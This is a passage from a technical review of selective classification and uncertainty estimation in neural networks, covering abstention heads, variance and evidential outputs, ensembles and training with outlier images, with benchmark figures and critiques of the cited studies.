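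Pugnana and colleagues then ranked the 18 methods. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce, and the Nemenyi test to identify which methods differed. The ensemble with softmax response always ranked first, but it was in a top group of 8 to 14 methods with no statistically significant difference between them. The size of this group depended on the coverage and the kind of dataset. They conclude that there is no clear winner.

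Even so, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, ConfidNet, REG and SELE each did significantly worse than the top methods at least once. Softmax response on a single network and Self-Adaptive Training with its abstention class never did. The benchmark used only one kind of network per dataset. It also resampled only the test images, so it did not measure how much the results would change if the networks were retrained.

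The benchmark also included a test in which the designer sets a maximum error rate and the method answers as many inputs as it can. The strictest limit was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. Under that limit, REG's error rate averaged about three times the limit. The ensemble's error rate stayed at about a third of the limit, and it answered 48% of inputs.

Selective error may not show which inputs a method declines. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the inputs SelectiveNet answered was 0.375 times its share of all inputs. At that ratio, if 20% of patients had a disease, 7.5% of the patients SelectiveNet answered for would have it. Deep Gamblers had a ratio nearly as low, and 11 of the 18 methods had ratios below 0.5. Only two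 methods kept the shares about equal. Both work without an extra output and decline an input when the classifier's own score for the rarer class falls between two limits.

Softmax response has also done well in research on failure detection, which tests how well a score separates a network's errors from its correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that a large study by Jaeger and colleagues (2023) found softmax response often hard to beat.

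### The gap to an ideal selector

Rabanser and Papernot compare each network with an ideal selector, which declines all wrong answers before any right ones. The ideal selector makes no errors at any coverage up to the network's accuracy, a. At a higher coverage c, its error rate is 1 − a/c. For the plain ImageNet-100 network, a is 0.857, so the ideal error at 90% coverage is about 4.8%. The network's actual error was 8.96%, a gap of about 4.2 percentage points. At 70% coverage the ideal error is zero, so the gap equals the network's actual error of 2.83%. The gap therefore adjusts for differences in base accuracy only when coverage is above a.

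No selector could close the gap completely if some images are ambiguous. Suppose a network's inputs fall into three equal groups, on which its answers are right 95%, 85% and 60% of the time, and it must answer two thirds of the inputs. The best choice of groups is the first two, which gives 90% accuracy. If the network's confidence score picks the first and third instead, accuracy is 77.5%. The ideal selector would reach 100%, so the gap is 22.5 points. Ranking the groups better could recover the 12.5 points that are ranking error. Recovering the other 10 would take a better classifier or clearer inputs.

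The breakdown's fifth term covers imperfect training and changes in the data after training. The terms can overlap, so measuring one doesn't always show how much removing it would narrow the gap.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. This can sometimes change the order of images' confidence scores when there are three classes, but not when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one image has logits −2, −3 and −3 and another has logits 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second image now has the higher confidence.

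Two images swap whenever the temperature at which their scores cross lies between 1 and the chosen T, so Rabanser and Papernot go too far in arguing that such swaps affect a vanishingly small share of inputs. Their experiments still support the practical point. They tested three sizes of image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and Stanford Cars. Temperature scaling made the networks' confidences more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and averaging five networks reduced it most.

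They also tested whether a network's features contain information about its errors that softmax response doesn't capture. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small loss predictor, which estimated from the network's 512 features whether the network's answer was wrong. They compared the predictor with the network's own estimate of error, one minus the largest class probability, and tracked how the predictor's advantage changed during training.

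The advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it grew considerably for the plain network but stayed near zero for Self-Adaptive Training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars it grew for every method except the ensemble. A loss predictor can gain an advantage by correcting overconfidence without improving the ranking. But the advantage also grew on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars after temperature scaling, which should have removed most of the general overconfidence. The features of those networks therefore probably contained information that could improve the ranking. The experiment measured how well the predictor estimated errors, but not how many errors would remain if it chose which inputs to answer.

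Rabanser and Papernot also use the theorem on loss prediction to bound the ranking error by the square root of twice the best predictor's advantage. An advantage of 0.01 would allow a ranking error of 14 percentage points, far larger than the differences between methods on ImageNet-100. Their proof also omits a division by the coverage, and including it would raise the bound to 20 points at 70% coverage. A small advantage is therefore weak evidence that a network's ranking is close to ideal.

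### Teaching the selection head to follow softmax response

If softmax response selects better than SelectiveNet's head, the head could learn from it. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, add this term to SelectiveNet's loss:

μ(g(x) − p_max(x)^γ)²

Here g(x) is the head's output, p_max is the softmax response, and μ sets the strength of the term. The power γ adjusts the target, which for p_max = 0.5 is 0.71 when γ is 0.5 and 0.18 when γ is 2.5. The term pulls the head's output towards the softmax response, but it also changes the classifier by pulling the class probabilities towards the head's output.

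On ImageNet-100, the new head had lower selective error than softmax response on the same network over most of the range. The table gives these errors in percent.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, head | SelectiveNet, softmax response | SYNC, head | SYNC, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.07 | 21.07 | 20.19 | 20.19 |
| 70% | 8.27 | 8.45 | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| 50% | 5.51 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
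| 20% | 4.37 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 2.33 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

This is the best evidence here for a learned selector. At 50% coverage, the SYNC head had a lower error than softmax response on either network, by more than the spread between runs. But its lead over softmax response on its own network is partly due to the new loss, which made softmax response worse at ranking. At that coverage, softmax response had an error of 5.60% on the SYNC network and 4.51% on the SelectiveNet network. At 20% and 10% coverage, softmax response on an ordinary SelectiveNet had a lower error than the SYNC head.

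Mishra and colleagues also break down the errors at 70% coverage for two networks of almost equal base accuracy. SelectiveNet was wrong on 19.86% of all the images and the SYNC network on 19.83%. Counting only the images they answered, SelectiveNet made about 272 errors (5.44% of the 5,000 test images) and the SYNC network about 250 (4.99%). The SYNC head therefore selected better than SelectiveNet's in this comparison, by about 22 errors.

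On CIFAR-100, softmax response usually remained the better selector. With γ = 1, the SYNC head had an error of 10.00% at 70% coverage, against 8.60% for softmax response on the same network. The main results use γ = 0.5 for the head and γ = 2.5 for softmax response, so they compare two different networks. Most of the errors reported for those settings match those in a separate comparison of γ values. If Mishra and colleagues chose γ from that comparison, they tuned it on the test images. On Stanford Cars, the errors at 70% coverage were similar, at 22.72% for the head and 23.05% for softmax response.

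The Deep Gamblers results in the SYNC comparison suggest that the older methods were not tested equally well. On ImageNet-100, the Deep Gamblers abstention class lowered the error only from 20.78% at full coverage to 18.92% at 70%, so it was almost useless for choosing which predictions to keep. Feng and colleagues lowered it from 13.49% to 3.30% with the same method. The comparison also leaves out Self-Adaptive Training, whose abstention class had the lowest error at 70% coverage on ImageNet-100 of the three extra outputs Feng and colleagues tested.

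## What can the output learn when the network fits its training data perfectly?

A head that predicts a network's errors needs examples of those errors to learn from. Suppose a network classifies 99.98% of its 50,000 training images correctly, but only 94% of 10,000 labelled images held out from training. It makes 10 errors on the training images and 600 on the held-out ones. A head that learns from the training images can be right 99.98% of the time by always outputting "correct". If it learns the average error rate, it will put the chance of an error at 0.02%, while the rate on new images is 6%, which is 300 times as high.

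The ten errors may also be unusual. A flexible network can eventually fit most labels, so the images it still gets wrong could be mislabelled or close to blank. The head would learn little from them about the fluffy dogs that the network will mistake for cats.

Designs that learn from ordinary labels have a similar problem. SelectiveNet lowers its selection value on images with an above-average loss, but if every training loss is close to zero, the losses differ too little for it to learn much. In Deep Gamblers, a network that gives each image's labelled class a probability near 1 gains nothing by abstaining, so training lowers the abstention output on every image. Self-Adaptive Training partly avoids this by lowering the target for an image's label when the network has given that label a low probability, so training stops pushing the network to fit the label exactly.

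### A graded target for the same images

Corbière and colleagues (2019) trained the head of ConfidNet to predict the probability that the base network gives to the true class, rather than whether the network is right or wrong. Because this target is graded, the head can learn from every training image even when the network makes no errors.

However, when the network classifies an image correctly, the true class is also the most probable class, so the target equals the softmax response. This holds for 49,990 of the 50,000 training images in the example. The head therefore mostly learns to copy a score the network already provides, and it can learn where that score is misleading from only ten images. The method needs another round of training but no extra data, and it can add little when the network fits its training data perfectly. This may help explain why ConfidNet performed significantly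 worse than the best methods at least once in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues.

### Learning from held-out errors

DEUP, a method by Lahlou and colleagues, trains its error predictor on held-out errors instead. In the example, this gives the predictor 600 mistakes to learn from, up from 10, and they are the kind the network makes on new images.

When a network predicts a quantity, its expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the square of the network's systematic error. If the error predictor outputs 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.09, the remaining 0.16 comes from systematic error, which more training data could reduce. This subtraction requires a separate estimate of the noise variance, and any error in that estimate carries over to the result.

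The main drawback is that images set aside for the error predictor can't train the classifier, which was also a problem for REG and SELE. A designer can reduce this problem by splitting the data into five parts and training five networks, each on a different four parts. Every image is then held out once, and at an error rate of 6% the 50,000 images provide about 3,000 errors. But this takes five times as much training, and the errors come from five networks that differ slightly from the final one.

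If the error predictor is flexible enough to fit all 600 errors exactly, it can also memorise them, and its outputs for new images may again be poor. If it does beat the network's self-estimate, the theorem on loss prediction implies that the network's probabilities contain an error that a designer could correct.

### Heads that output a variance

A network that estimates a person's age from a photograph can have a second head that outputs a variance, which is the squared error to expect. The prediction μ and the variance σ² define a bell curve. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the density that this curve gives to the true value y. Apart from a constant, this Gaussian loss is

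½[log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²]

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a small variance when the prediction is wrong. The derivative with respect to σ² is (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴), which is zero when σ² = (y − μ)², so the best variance for a training example is its squared residual.

With that variance, the loss is log|y − μ| + ½, which falls without bound as the residual approaches zero. It is 0.5 for a residual of 1, −4.1 for a residual of 0.01 and −8.7 for a residual of 0.0001. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that once the residual is zero, the loss falls faster as the variance shrinks, because its derivative with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²).

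Suppose the training residuals are all about 0.01, and the head learns a standard deviation of 0.01. If the prediction for a new photograph is off by 0.5, the error is 50 times the predicted standard deviation. The loss on that photograph is about 1,245, compared with −0.19 if the head had output 0.5. Nothing in the training data would make the head output a larger value for the new photograph, because its values at all the surrounding training examples are tiny.

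Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that one perfectly fitted example is enough to make the loss unbounded. Restricting the prediction μ doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a very smooth curve can happen to pass through a training point. They therefore penalise large weights in both the network that predicts μ and the one that predicts the variance.

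What the two outputs learn depends on the balance between the penalties. If the penalty on the prediction is too small, the residuals and the variances both vanish. If it is too large, the prediction goes flat and the variance accounts for the remaining variation, so the network models a sine wave as a constant with a lot of noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found a region of settings between these failures in which both outputs adapt to the data. The pattern was similar across datasets, so they could search along a line of settings instead of a whole plane. The search still requires training several networks, which Jordahn and colleagues consider impractical for many large models.

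### When the variance head harms the prediction

A variance head can also predict too much variance, which can stop the network from learning. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the gradient for μ, which is the residual divided by σ². Suppose the residual and standard deviation are both 0.1 for one example and both 1 for another. With squared-error loss, the gradient is ten times larger for the second example. With the Gaussian loss, it is 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the first and 1 for the second, so training gives more weight to the example that the network already fits better.

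Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on a sine wave with very little noise. A network trained with the squared-error loss reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. One trained with the Gaussian loss still had not fitted the whole wave after 10 million updates, because its variance head had treated part of the wave as noise, which weakened the training signal for that part.

Their fix, β-NLL, multiplies each example's Gaussian loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a fixed weight. Setting β = 0 leaves the loss unchanged, while β = 1 makes the prediction learn as it would from squared error. They found that β = 0.5 usually gave the best compromise. In the two-example case, this value makes the pushes equal.

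This repair doesn't prevent the variance from collapsing under a perfect fit, because gradient descent still lowers σ² for any β when the residual is zero.

Jordahn and colleagues didn't see the damage to predictions in their own experiments. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with ages, all the methods they tested had an average error of about 4.9 years. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the Gaussian loss on held-out data was lowest, before the predictions had finished improving. Stopping early would not explain the sine-wave result, because that network had far more training than it should have needed.

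### How much held-out data repairs

The variances did collapse in the UTKFace experiment. Jordahn and colleagues measured the Gaussian loss on test images, then used held-out images to find a single factor to multiply all of a network's variances by. The table gives the test loss before and after this correction (lower is better).

| Method | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss | 27.4 | 3.37 |
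| β-NLL | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| Variance head that can't affect the shared features | 104 | 3.60 |
| The same variance for every image | – | 3.43 |
| Variance heads trained on held-out images | – | 3.25 |

Rescaling improved the score greatly, mostly by correcting the overall size of the predicted errors. A single variance for every image scored 3.43, and the variance head trained with the Gaussian loss was only 0.06 better after rescaling. This means the head assigned about 6% more probability density to the true ages, on average, than the single variance did.

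Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed variances often still ranked inputs correctly. That ranking is enough for a system that only has to decline its least reliable predictions, so even a badly scaled variance head might be useful there. The networks may not have fit their training data perfectly, though, because training stopped when predictions were best on held-out data. On two tabular datasets, where training stopped very early, rescaling made little difference. If all the residuals had reached zero, nothing in the loss would have kept one variance larger than another.

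Their own method fits the variance entirely on held-out data. It leaves a trained network's predictions unchanged and attaches a small variance head to the features at each layer. Each head computes a weighted sum of those features and converts it into a positive number. The method then averages the bell curves from all the heads. On UTKFace, this gave a test loss of 3.25, which corresponds to about 20% more probability density on the true ages than using the same variance for every image.

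On one energy prediction task from QM9, a dataset of molecular properties, the method outperformed variance heads trained along with the network using only 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. Jordahn and colleagues also applied it to two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, where retraining with a variance head would have been infeasible. When they removed predictions in order of predicted variance, starting with the highest, the average error of the rest fell almost as fast as if they had known the true errors. These results support an extra output more strongly than the image classifier results did, but an ordinary regression network has no softmax response that the extra output would need to outperform.

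Making the heads more flexible didn't reliably help. A head with an extra hidden layer could fail badly without a carefully chosen penalty on its weights. It also had about a hundred times as many parameters as the simple heads.

### What the shared features leave out

A variance head needs features that predict the size of the errors, and these may differ from the features that predict the answer. Jordahn and colleagues give an example with two inputs, where the average outcome depends only on x₁ and the noise depends only on x₂. A network trained to predict the average can discard x₂, and a variance head on its last layer would then have no information about how the noise varies.

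They tested whether this happens in practice by comparing simple heads on different layers across 13 prediction tasks. The head on the last layer did worse than the head on the best earlier layer on every task. On ten tasks, a more flexible head on the last layer closed the gap, so the last layer still contained the information but a weighted sum couldn't extract it. On UTKFace and one of the QM9 tasks, the flexible head did not close the gap, which suggests that the network had lost something useful.

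A smooth classifier has to be uncertain near a boundary between classes. Suppose a two-class network gives both classes a probability of 0.5 at some point, and the difference between its logits changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.5 from that point, the difference is at most 1, so the larger class probability is at most 0.73. A variance head lacks this protection because it can be just as smooth and output 0.0001 everywhere, like the flat "don't know" output in the four-point example.

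### Heads that output a distribution over probabilities

A class probability of 0.7 for "cat" can mean that 70% of such images are known to show cats, or that the true share is uncertain and 0.7 is the best guess. Evidential networks try to distinguish the two by outputting a distribution over class probabilities, usually as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. With two classes, the parameters 7 and 3 give an average of 0.7 for the first class and a standard deviation of about 0.14, while 70 and 30 give the same average with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

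The labels don't contain what this output needs, according to Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the network outputs a distribution R, and the loss is L(R, cat) or L(R, dog) depending on the label. If the true probability of a cat is itself uncertain, with an average of m, the expected loss is

m·L(R, cat) + (1 − m)·L(R, dog)

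This formula depends on the probability only through its average, m, so any given output has the same expected loss whether the probability is certainly 0.7 or equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. Therefore, no loss on single labels can make the correct distribution the only best output in both cases.

Bengs and colleagues aim to prove the stronger claim that, for certain kinds of loss, the correct distribution need not even be among the best outputs. They acknowledge that their conditions don't cover every loss. One of the conditions also appears too broad. With two classes, it includes the loss (1 − q)², where q is the average probability that R gives to the observed label, even though the correct distribution minimises the expected value of this loss. Every other distribution with the same average also minimises it, so the loss still doesn't favour the correct spread.

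Evidential networks add a penalty to keep the output distribution from becoming too narrow, but the spread then depends on the penalty's weight, λ. A common loss is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over the output distribution, plus λ times the distribution's divergence from a uniform one.

For example, suppose that of ten identical photographs, seven are labelled "cat" and three "dog". With λ = 0.1 and the usual logarithmic loss, the best Dirichlet parameters are 8 and 4, which give a standard deviation of 0.13. With 10,000 identical photographs and 7,000 "cat" labels, the average loss is the same, so the best parameters are still 8 and 4. But the correct standard deviation is about 0.005, because 10,000 labels determine the share of cats much more precisely than ten.

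Setting λ to one divided by the number of photographs would give the right answer in both cases. But real photographs are rarely identical. The network bases its output for a new image on many examples that resemble it to different degrees, so there is no simple count of how many apply. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning this kind of uncertainty requires a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which probabilities are plausible.

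If the network can fit each training photograph separately, each has only one label, so a perfect fit gives them all the same uncertainty. With λ = 0.1, the best parameters are 11 for the labelled class and 1 for the other, whether the photograph is clear or blurred.

The regression version has the same weakness as a variance head. Amini and colleagues (2020) use four outputs to describe a distribution over bell curves, and penalise strong evidence in proportion to the size of the residual. When the residual reaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the rest of the loss falls without bound as the output that controls the noise level approaches zero.

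### Successes and criticism of evidential heads

Evidential heads have nevertheless done well in some tests. Sensoy and colleagues (2018) trained one on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. Its class probabilities on the letters were far more spread out than those of the other methods compared, including an ensemble, and its accuracy on digits remained normal. High uncertainty is useful here because a letter has no correct digit. The theorem doesn't rule out this result, because it concerns what the labels reward, and the output for a letter also depends on the penalty and the network's design.

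Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these outputs measure epistemic uncertainty in a relative sense, not an absolute one. A relative measure could still rank inputs within one network, but its values wouldn't show how much the network has left to learn. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) objects that these theoretical criticisms, including those by Bengs and colleagues, don't sufficiently explain how the methods behave in practice.

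Evidential methods have also done poorly at detecting ordinary errors. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) included PostNet, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution, in a comparison on two collections of medical images. PostNet's epistemic score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.559 on one collection, which is close to guessing, and 0.751 on the other. Monte Carlo dropout had 0.768 and 0.829. This evidence is limited because Xu and Fan were testing their own competing method.

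### Two labels for the same input

Paired labels provide some of the information that single labels lack. Johnson and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two labels for the same input. This helps in the earlier example, where two groups both get a score of 0.7 for "cat" but have true shares of 90% and 50%.

Suppose two annotators label each image independently, and each chooses "cat" with a probability equal to the image's share. Both choose "cat" for 0.9² = 81% of the images in the first group and 0.5² = 25% in the second, an average of 53%. If the share were 70% for every image, both would choose it for only 49%. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the true shares, so their standard deviation around the network's answer is 0.2.

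A network that learns to predict pairs of labels can output both the 53% and the 70%, and comparing them shows that it is missing a distinction between images. Single labels can't show this because they average 70% whether or not the network is missing a distinction. Two labels per image reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not the full shape of their distribution.

The second label has to be an independent draw. A company can pay another annotator to label a photograph, but a hospital can't observe a second independent outcome for the same patient. Annotators who share a misconception will also agree too often, which inflates the estimated variance. A perfect fit undermines this method too. If the network memorises every training pair, two "cat" labels produce a predicted agreement of 100% and an estimated variance of zero, even if the image is ambiguous.

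### Scores that don't need errors

Some methods measure how sensitive a prediction is instead of learning from the network's mistakes. CUPID adds a module with two branches to a trained network. One branch learns to output a variance through the Gaussian loss. The other is trained to change the network's internal features as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, and the epistemic score is how much the prediction still changes. The second branch's loss uses no labels, so it doesn't depend on the network making errors.

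On the medical images, the variance branch detected errors with an AUROC of 0.870 on one collection and 0.769 on the other. The epistemic score's AUROCs were 0.769 and 0.855, in the same order. Each did better than dropout on one collection, but a designer would need labelled held-out images to know which to use.

A more common alternative is to train an ensemble of networks from different random weights and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Networks that all fit the training data perfectly can still disagree on new inputs, so this measure seems to avoid the problem of having too few training errors to learn from.

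Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, examines what ensemble disagreement measures in linear models with more weights than examples. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 1. Training sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ doesn't affect the prediction for that example. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each model predicts its initial w₂, so the predictions have the same standard deviation as the starting weights. Raising that standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 makes the disagreement ten times larger, although the data are the same.

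In general, the variance of the predictions is α²d², where α is the standard deviation of the initial weights and d is the length of the part of the new input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. If the true weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²d². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and found a median error of 1.9%.

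Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the missing knowledge is right about the size of the disagreement but too strong about the ranking. In the linear model, both variances are proportional to d², so an ensemble ranks new inputs correctly whatever the value of α. A designer who can set a threshold using representative inputs may not need the correct scale. The formula and the ranking may not hold for deep networks, whose features change during training.

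Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favourable to ensembles. They compare ensembles with a bootstrap, which retrains the model on randomly reweighted versions of the training data. They prove that the bootstrap gives the correct epistemic uncertainty as the data grow, if the model can represent the true probabilities and meets several other conditions. In their experiments, most of the bootstrap's uncertainty came from randomness in training, which an ensemble also captures, rather than from reweighting the data.

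The proof requires enough data to determine the model's parameters, so it doesn't cover a network with many perfect fits. In Young's linear example, all the disagreement comes from randomness in training, and the size of that disagreement is arbitrary. So even when training randomness contributes much of an ensemble's disagreement, its uncertainty estimate may still be on the wrong scale.

Ensembles can also agree when important information is missing. Young describes tasks whose inputs are either 0 or 1. At input 0, the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, they match a hidden bit 90% of the time, and this bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in each new task. A network receives data about a task only from input 0, so the data contain no information about the bit. However many examples the network receives, knowing the bit would reduce the uncertainty about a label at input 1 by 0.368 nats.

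Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Without the hidden bit, the best prediction at input 1 is 50%, and all eight networks learned it. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, so an ordinary calibration check would not reveal anything wrong. If the labels at input 1 always matched the bit, one labelled example from there would remove all the uncertainty, but more examples from input 0 would not reduce it.

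## Do examples labelled “unknown” teach a network to flag new unknowns?

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and loss predictors learn only from familiar inputs. A designer can also collect photographs of aeroplanes, furniture and street signs, and train the extra output to be high on those and low on cats and dogs. In the one-dimensional example, two points labelled "unknown" raised the "don't know" output near −6 and 6 but left it at 0 in the gap. The same problem arises with photographs, because the designer can collect examples of only some of the things that are neither cats nor dogs.

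### What the labels ask the network to output

The target for the collected images is usually either an abstention class or, as in outlier exposure, an even split over the ordinary classes.

Let q be the chance that an image came from the collected unknowns, given what it looks like and how the training set is mixed. Let p_k be the chance that it belongs to class k if it is familiar. With unlimited data, the best value for the abstention class is q. With an even split over K classes, the best output for class k is

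(1 − q)·p_k + q/K

A clear image of a cat has q = 0, and its "cat" output is 1. A blurred image that could equally be a cat or a dog also has q = 0, but its two class outputs are 0.5 each. An image of an aeroplane like those in the collection has q = 1, and its class outputs are also 0.5 each. An even split therefore gives the same outputs for the blurred image and the aeroplane, which is fine if the system declines both. An abstention class gives 0 for the blurred image and 1 for the aeroplane, so a system could send the blurred image to an expert and discard the aeroplane.

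*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) finds that detectors based on either target can combine these two kinds of information. It also reports that a plain familiar-or-not output is a powerful detector if it is trained together with the classifier. In every version, q depends on the density ratio for the outside source that the designer supplied.

### An abstention class trained on 100,000 assorted images

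Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, used the simplest version. They added 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of web images, to the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set and put them all in the abstention class. The loss is the ordinary classification loss with one more class, so it has no penalty weight to tune. At test time, the probability of the abstention class is the score used to flag unknowns.

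The table shows how well the score separated CIFAR-100 test images from five other sources, compared with softmax response on an ordinary ResNet-34.

| Outside source | Softmax response, AUROC | Abstention class, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.785 | 0.877 |
| Places (Places365) | 0.798 | 0.934 |
| Objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.866 | 0.976 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.879 | 0.987 |
| Random noise | 0.808 | 0.997 |

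These gains are large, even though nobody had chosen the 100,000 images to resemble the test sources. They are also surprising on theoretical grounds, because the logit of the abstention class is one weighted sum of the features. It is high only for images whose features point in a particular direction, and the features of unknown images could point in any direction. The earlier layers seem to have learned to give very different images, even random noise, features that point in the direction the abstention class needs. On the most favourable reading, the network learned roughly the boundary between CIFAR images and everything else, and not just what Tiny Images pictures look like.

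Thulasidasan and colleagues point out that their method was the only one in this comparison with access to outside images, so the table shows the value of those images, not of the extra class. Tiny Images is so broad that it probably also contains rooms, streets and household objects like those in three of the test sources. House numbers, which it may cover less well, were the hardest to detect. A threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged about 40% of the familiar images, compared with 55% for softmax response. Noise detection was also less dependable than the table suggests. With a different network design, the AUROC for noise averaged 0.900 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.118.

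The same method gave mixed results on text. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with Wikipedia sentences as the unknowns. It distinguished restaurant reviews and a second collection of film reviews from the kind of film-review sentences it was trained to label almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99. But those reviews are also positive or negative, so a system that declined them would often reject answerable inputs. On picture captions, which mostly express no opinion, the AUROC was only 0.707, whereas outlier exposure had reached 0.883.

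### Two losses that avoid an extra class

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) argue in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax thresholds and an unknown class both help but are generally insufficient. A threshold fails when the network gives an unknown image a high probability of belonging to a known class. An unknown class requires the network to map all unfamiliar inputs to one region of the feature space, even those that resemble known classes.

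The entropic open-set loss keeps the usual loss for images from known classes. For an unknown image, the loss is the average of −log p_k over the known classes, where p_k is the probability the network gives class k. If the known classes are "cat" and "dog" and the image shows an aeroplane, the loss is about 1.1 when the network gives "cat" 0.88 and "dog" 0.12. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the network gives each class 0.5.

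The second loss, called Objectosphere, also controls the length ‖F‖ of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. It adds

λ·max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a known image, and λ·‖F‖² for an unknown one

where ξ is the minimum length wanted for known images and λ sets the strength. If ξ is 5 and an image's features have length 3, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 4 for a known image, which lengthens the vector, and 9 for an unknown one, which shortens it. If the last layer has no constant terms, features of length zero make every logit zero, so all the classes get the same probability. The idea builds on a tendency that ordinary networks already show. In a small digit classifier with the usual loss, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar characters. With Objectosphere, the averages were 77 and 2.

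Dhamija and colleagues set each threshold so that the network accepted 1% of the unknown test images, then measured the share of all known images that it both accepted and classified correctly. In the first column below, the known images are handwritten digits, the training unknowns are Latin letters and the test unknowns are Devanagari characters. In the other two columns, the known images come from CIFAR-10 and the training unknowns come from half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes. The figures are percentages.

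| Training method | Devanagari characters | House numbers | Other half of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no unknowns | 7.8 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Unknown class | 75.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.6 | 50.7 | 36.0 |
| Objectosphere, score multiplied by feature length | – | 54.5 | 43.3 |

The first column exaggerates the weakness of an unknown class, because that network had only two features and so very little room for a separate region. The networks in the other experiments had 1,024 features, and there the unknown class did about as well as the entropic loss on the rest of CIFAR-100 and better on house numbers. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than training with no unknowns. Training with half of CIFAR-100 as unknowns evidently helped the network flag the other half, but helped little with house numbers.

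### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used nearly the same loss with much larger and more varied collections of unknowns. They added the entropic term for unknowns to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They usually took an already trained network and trained it with this loss for ten more passes through the data. The score was still softmax response, so the network had no extra output.

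Training with Tiny Images as the outside collection raised the average AUROC over a range of unfamiliar sources from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as its unknowns also got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a separate head, the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor, with outside images. The table gives average AUROCs for networks of the same design.

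| Known images | Softmax response | Confidence branch | Confidence branch with outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.869 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.776 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.653 | 0.634 | 0.906 |

Adding the head changed the AUROC by −0.02 to +0.04, while giving it outside images added 0.04 to 0.27. The experiment didn't test softmax response with outside images on the same networks. In the main experiment, which used slightly different networks, that combination scored higher than the branch with outside images on all three datasets.

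Researchers disagree about whether an abstention class works better than an even split. Hendrycks and colleagues found that such a class did worse, even when trained with outside images. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the opposite in most of their image tests, but they compared their own networks with published scores for outlier exposure, the even-split method. Those scores came from the short additional training, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that using outside images from the start can work better. Neither result settles the question, and the choice of target seems to matter less than which images the designer collects.

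### Which unknowns carry over to others

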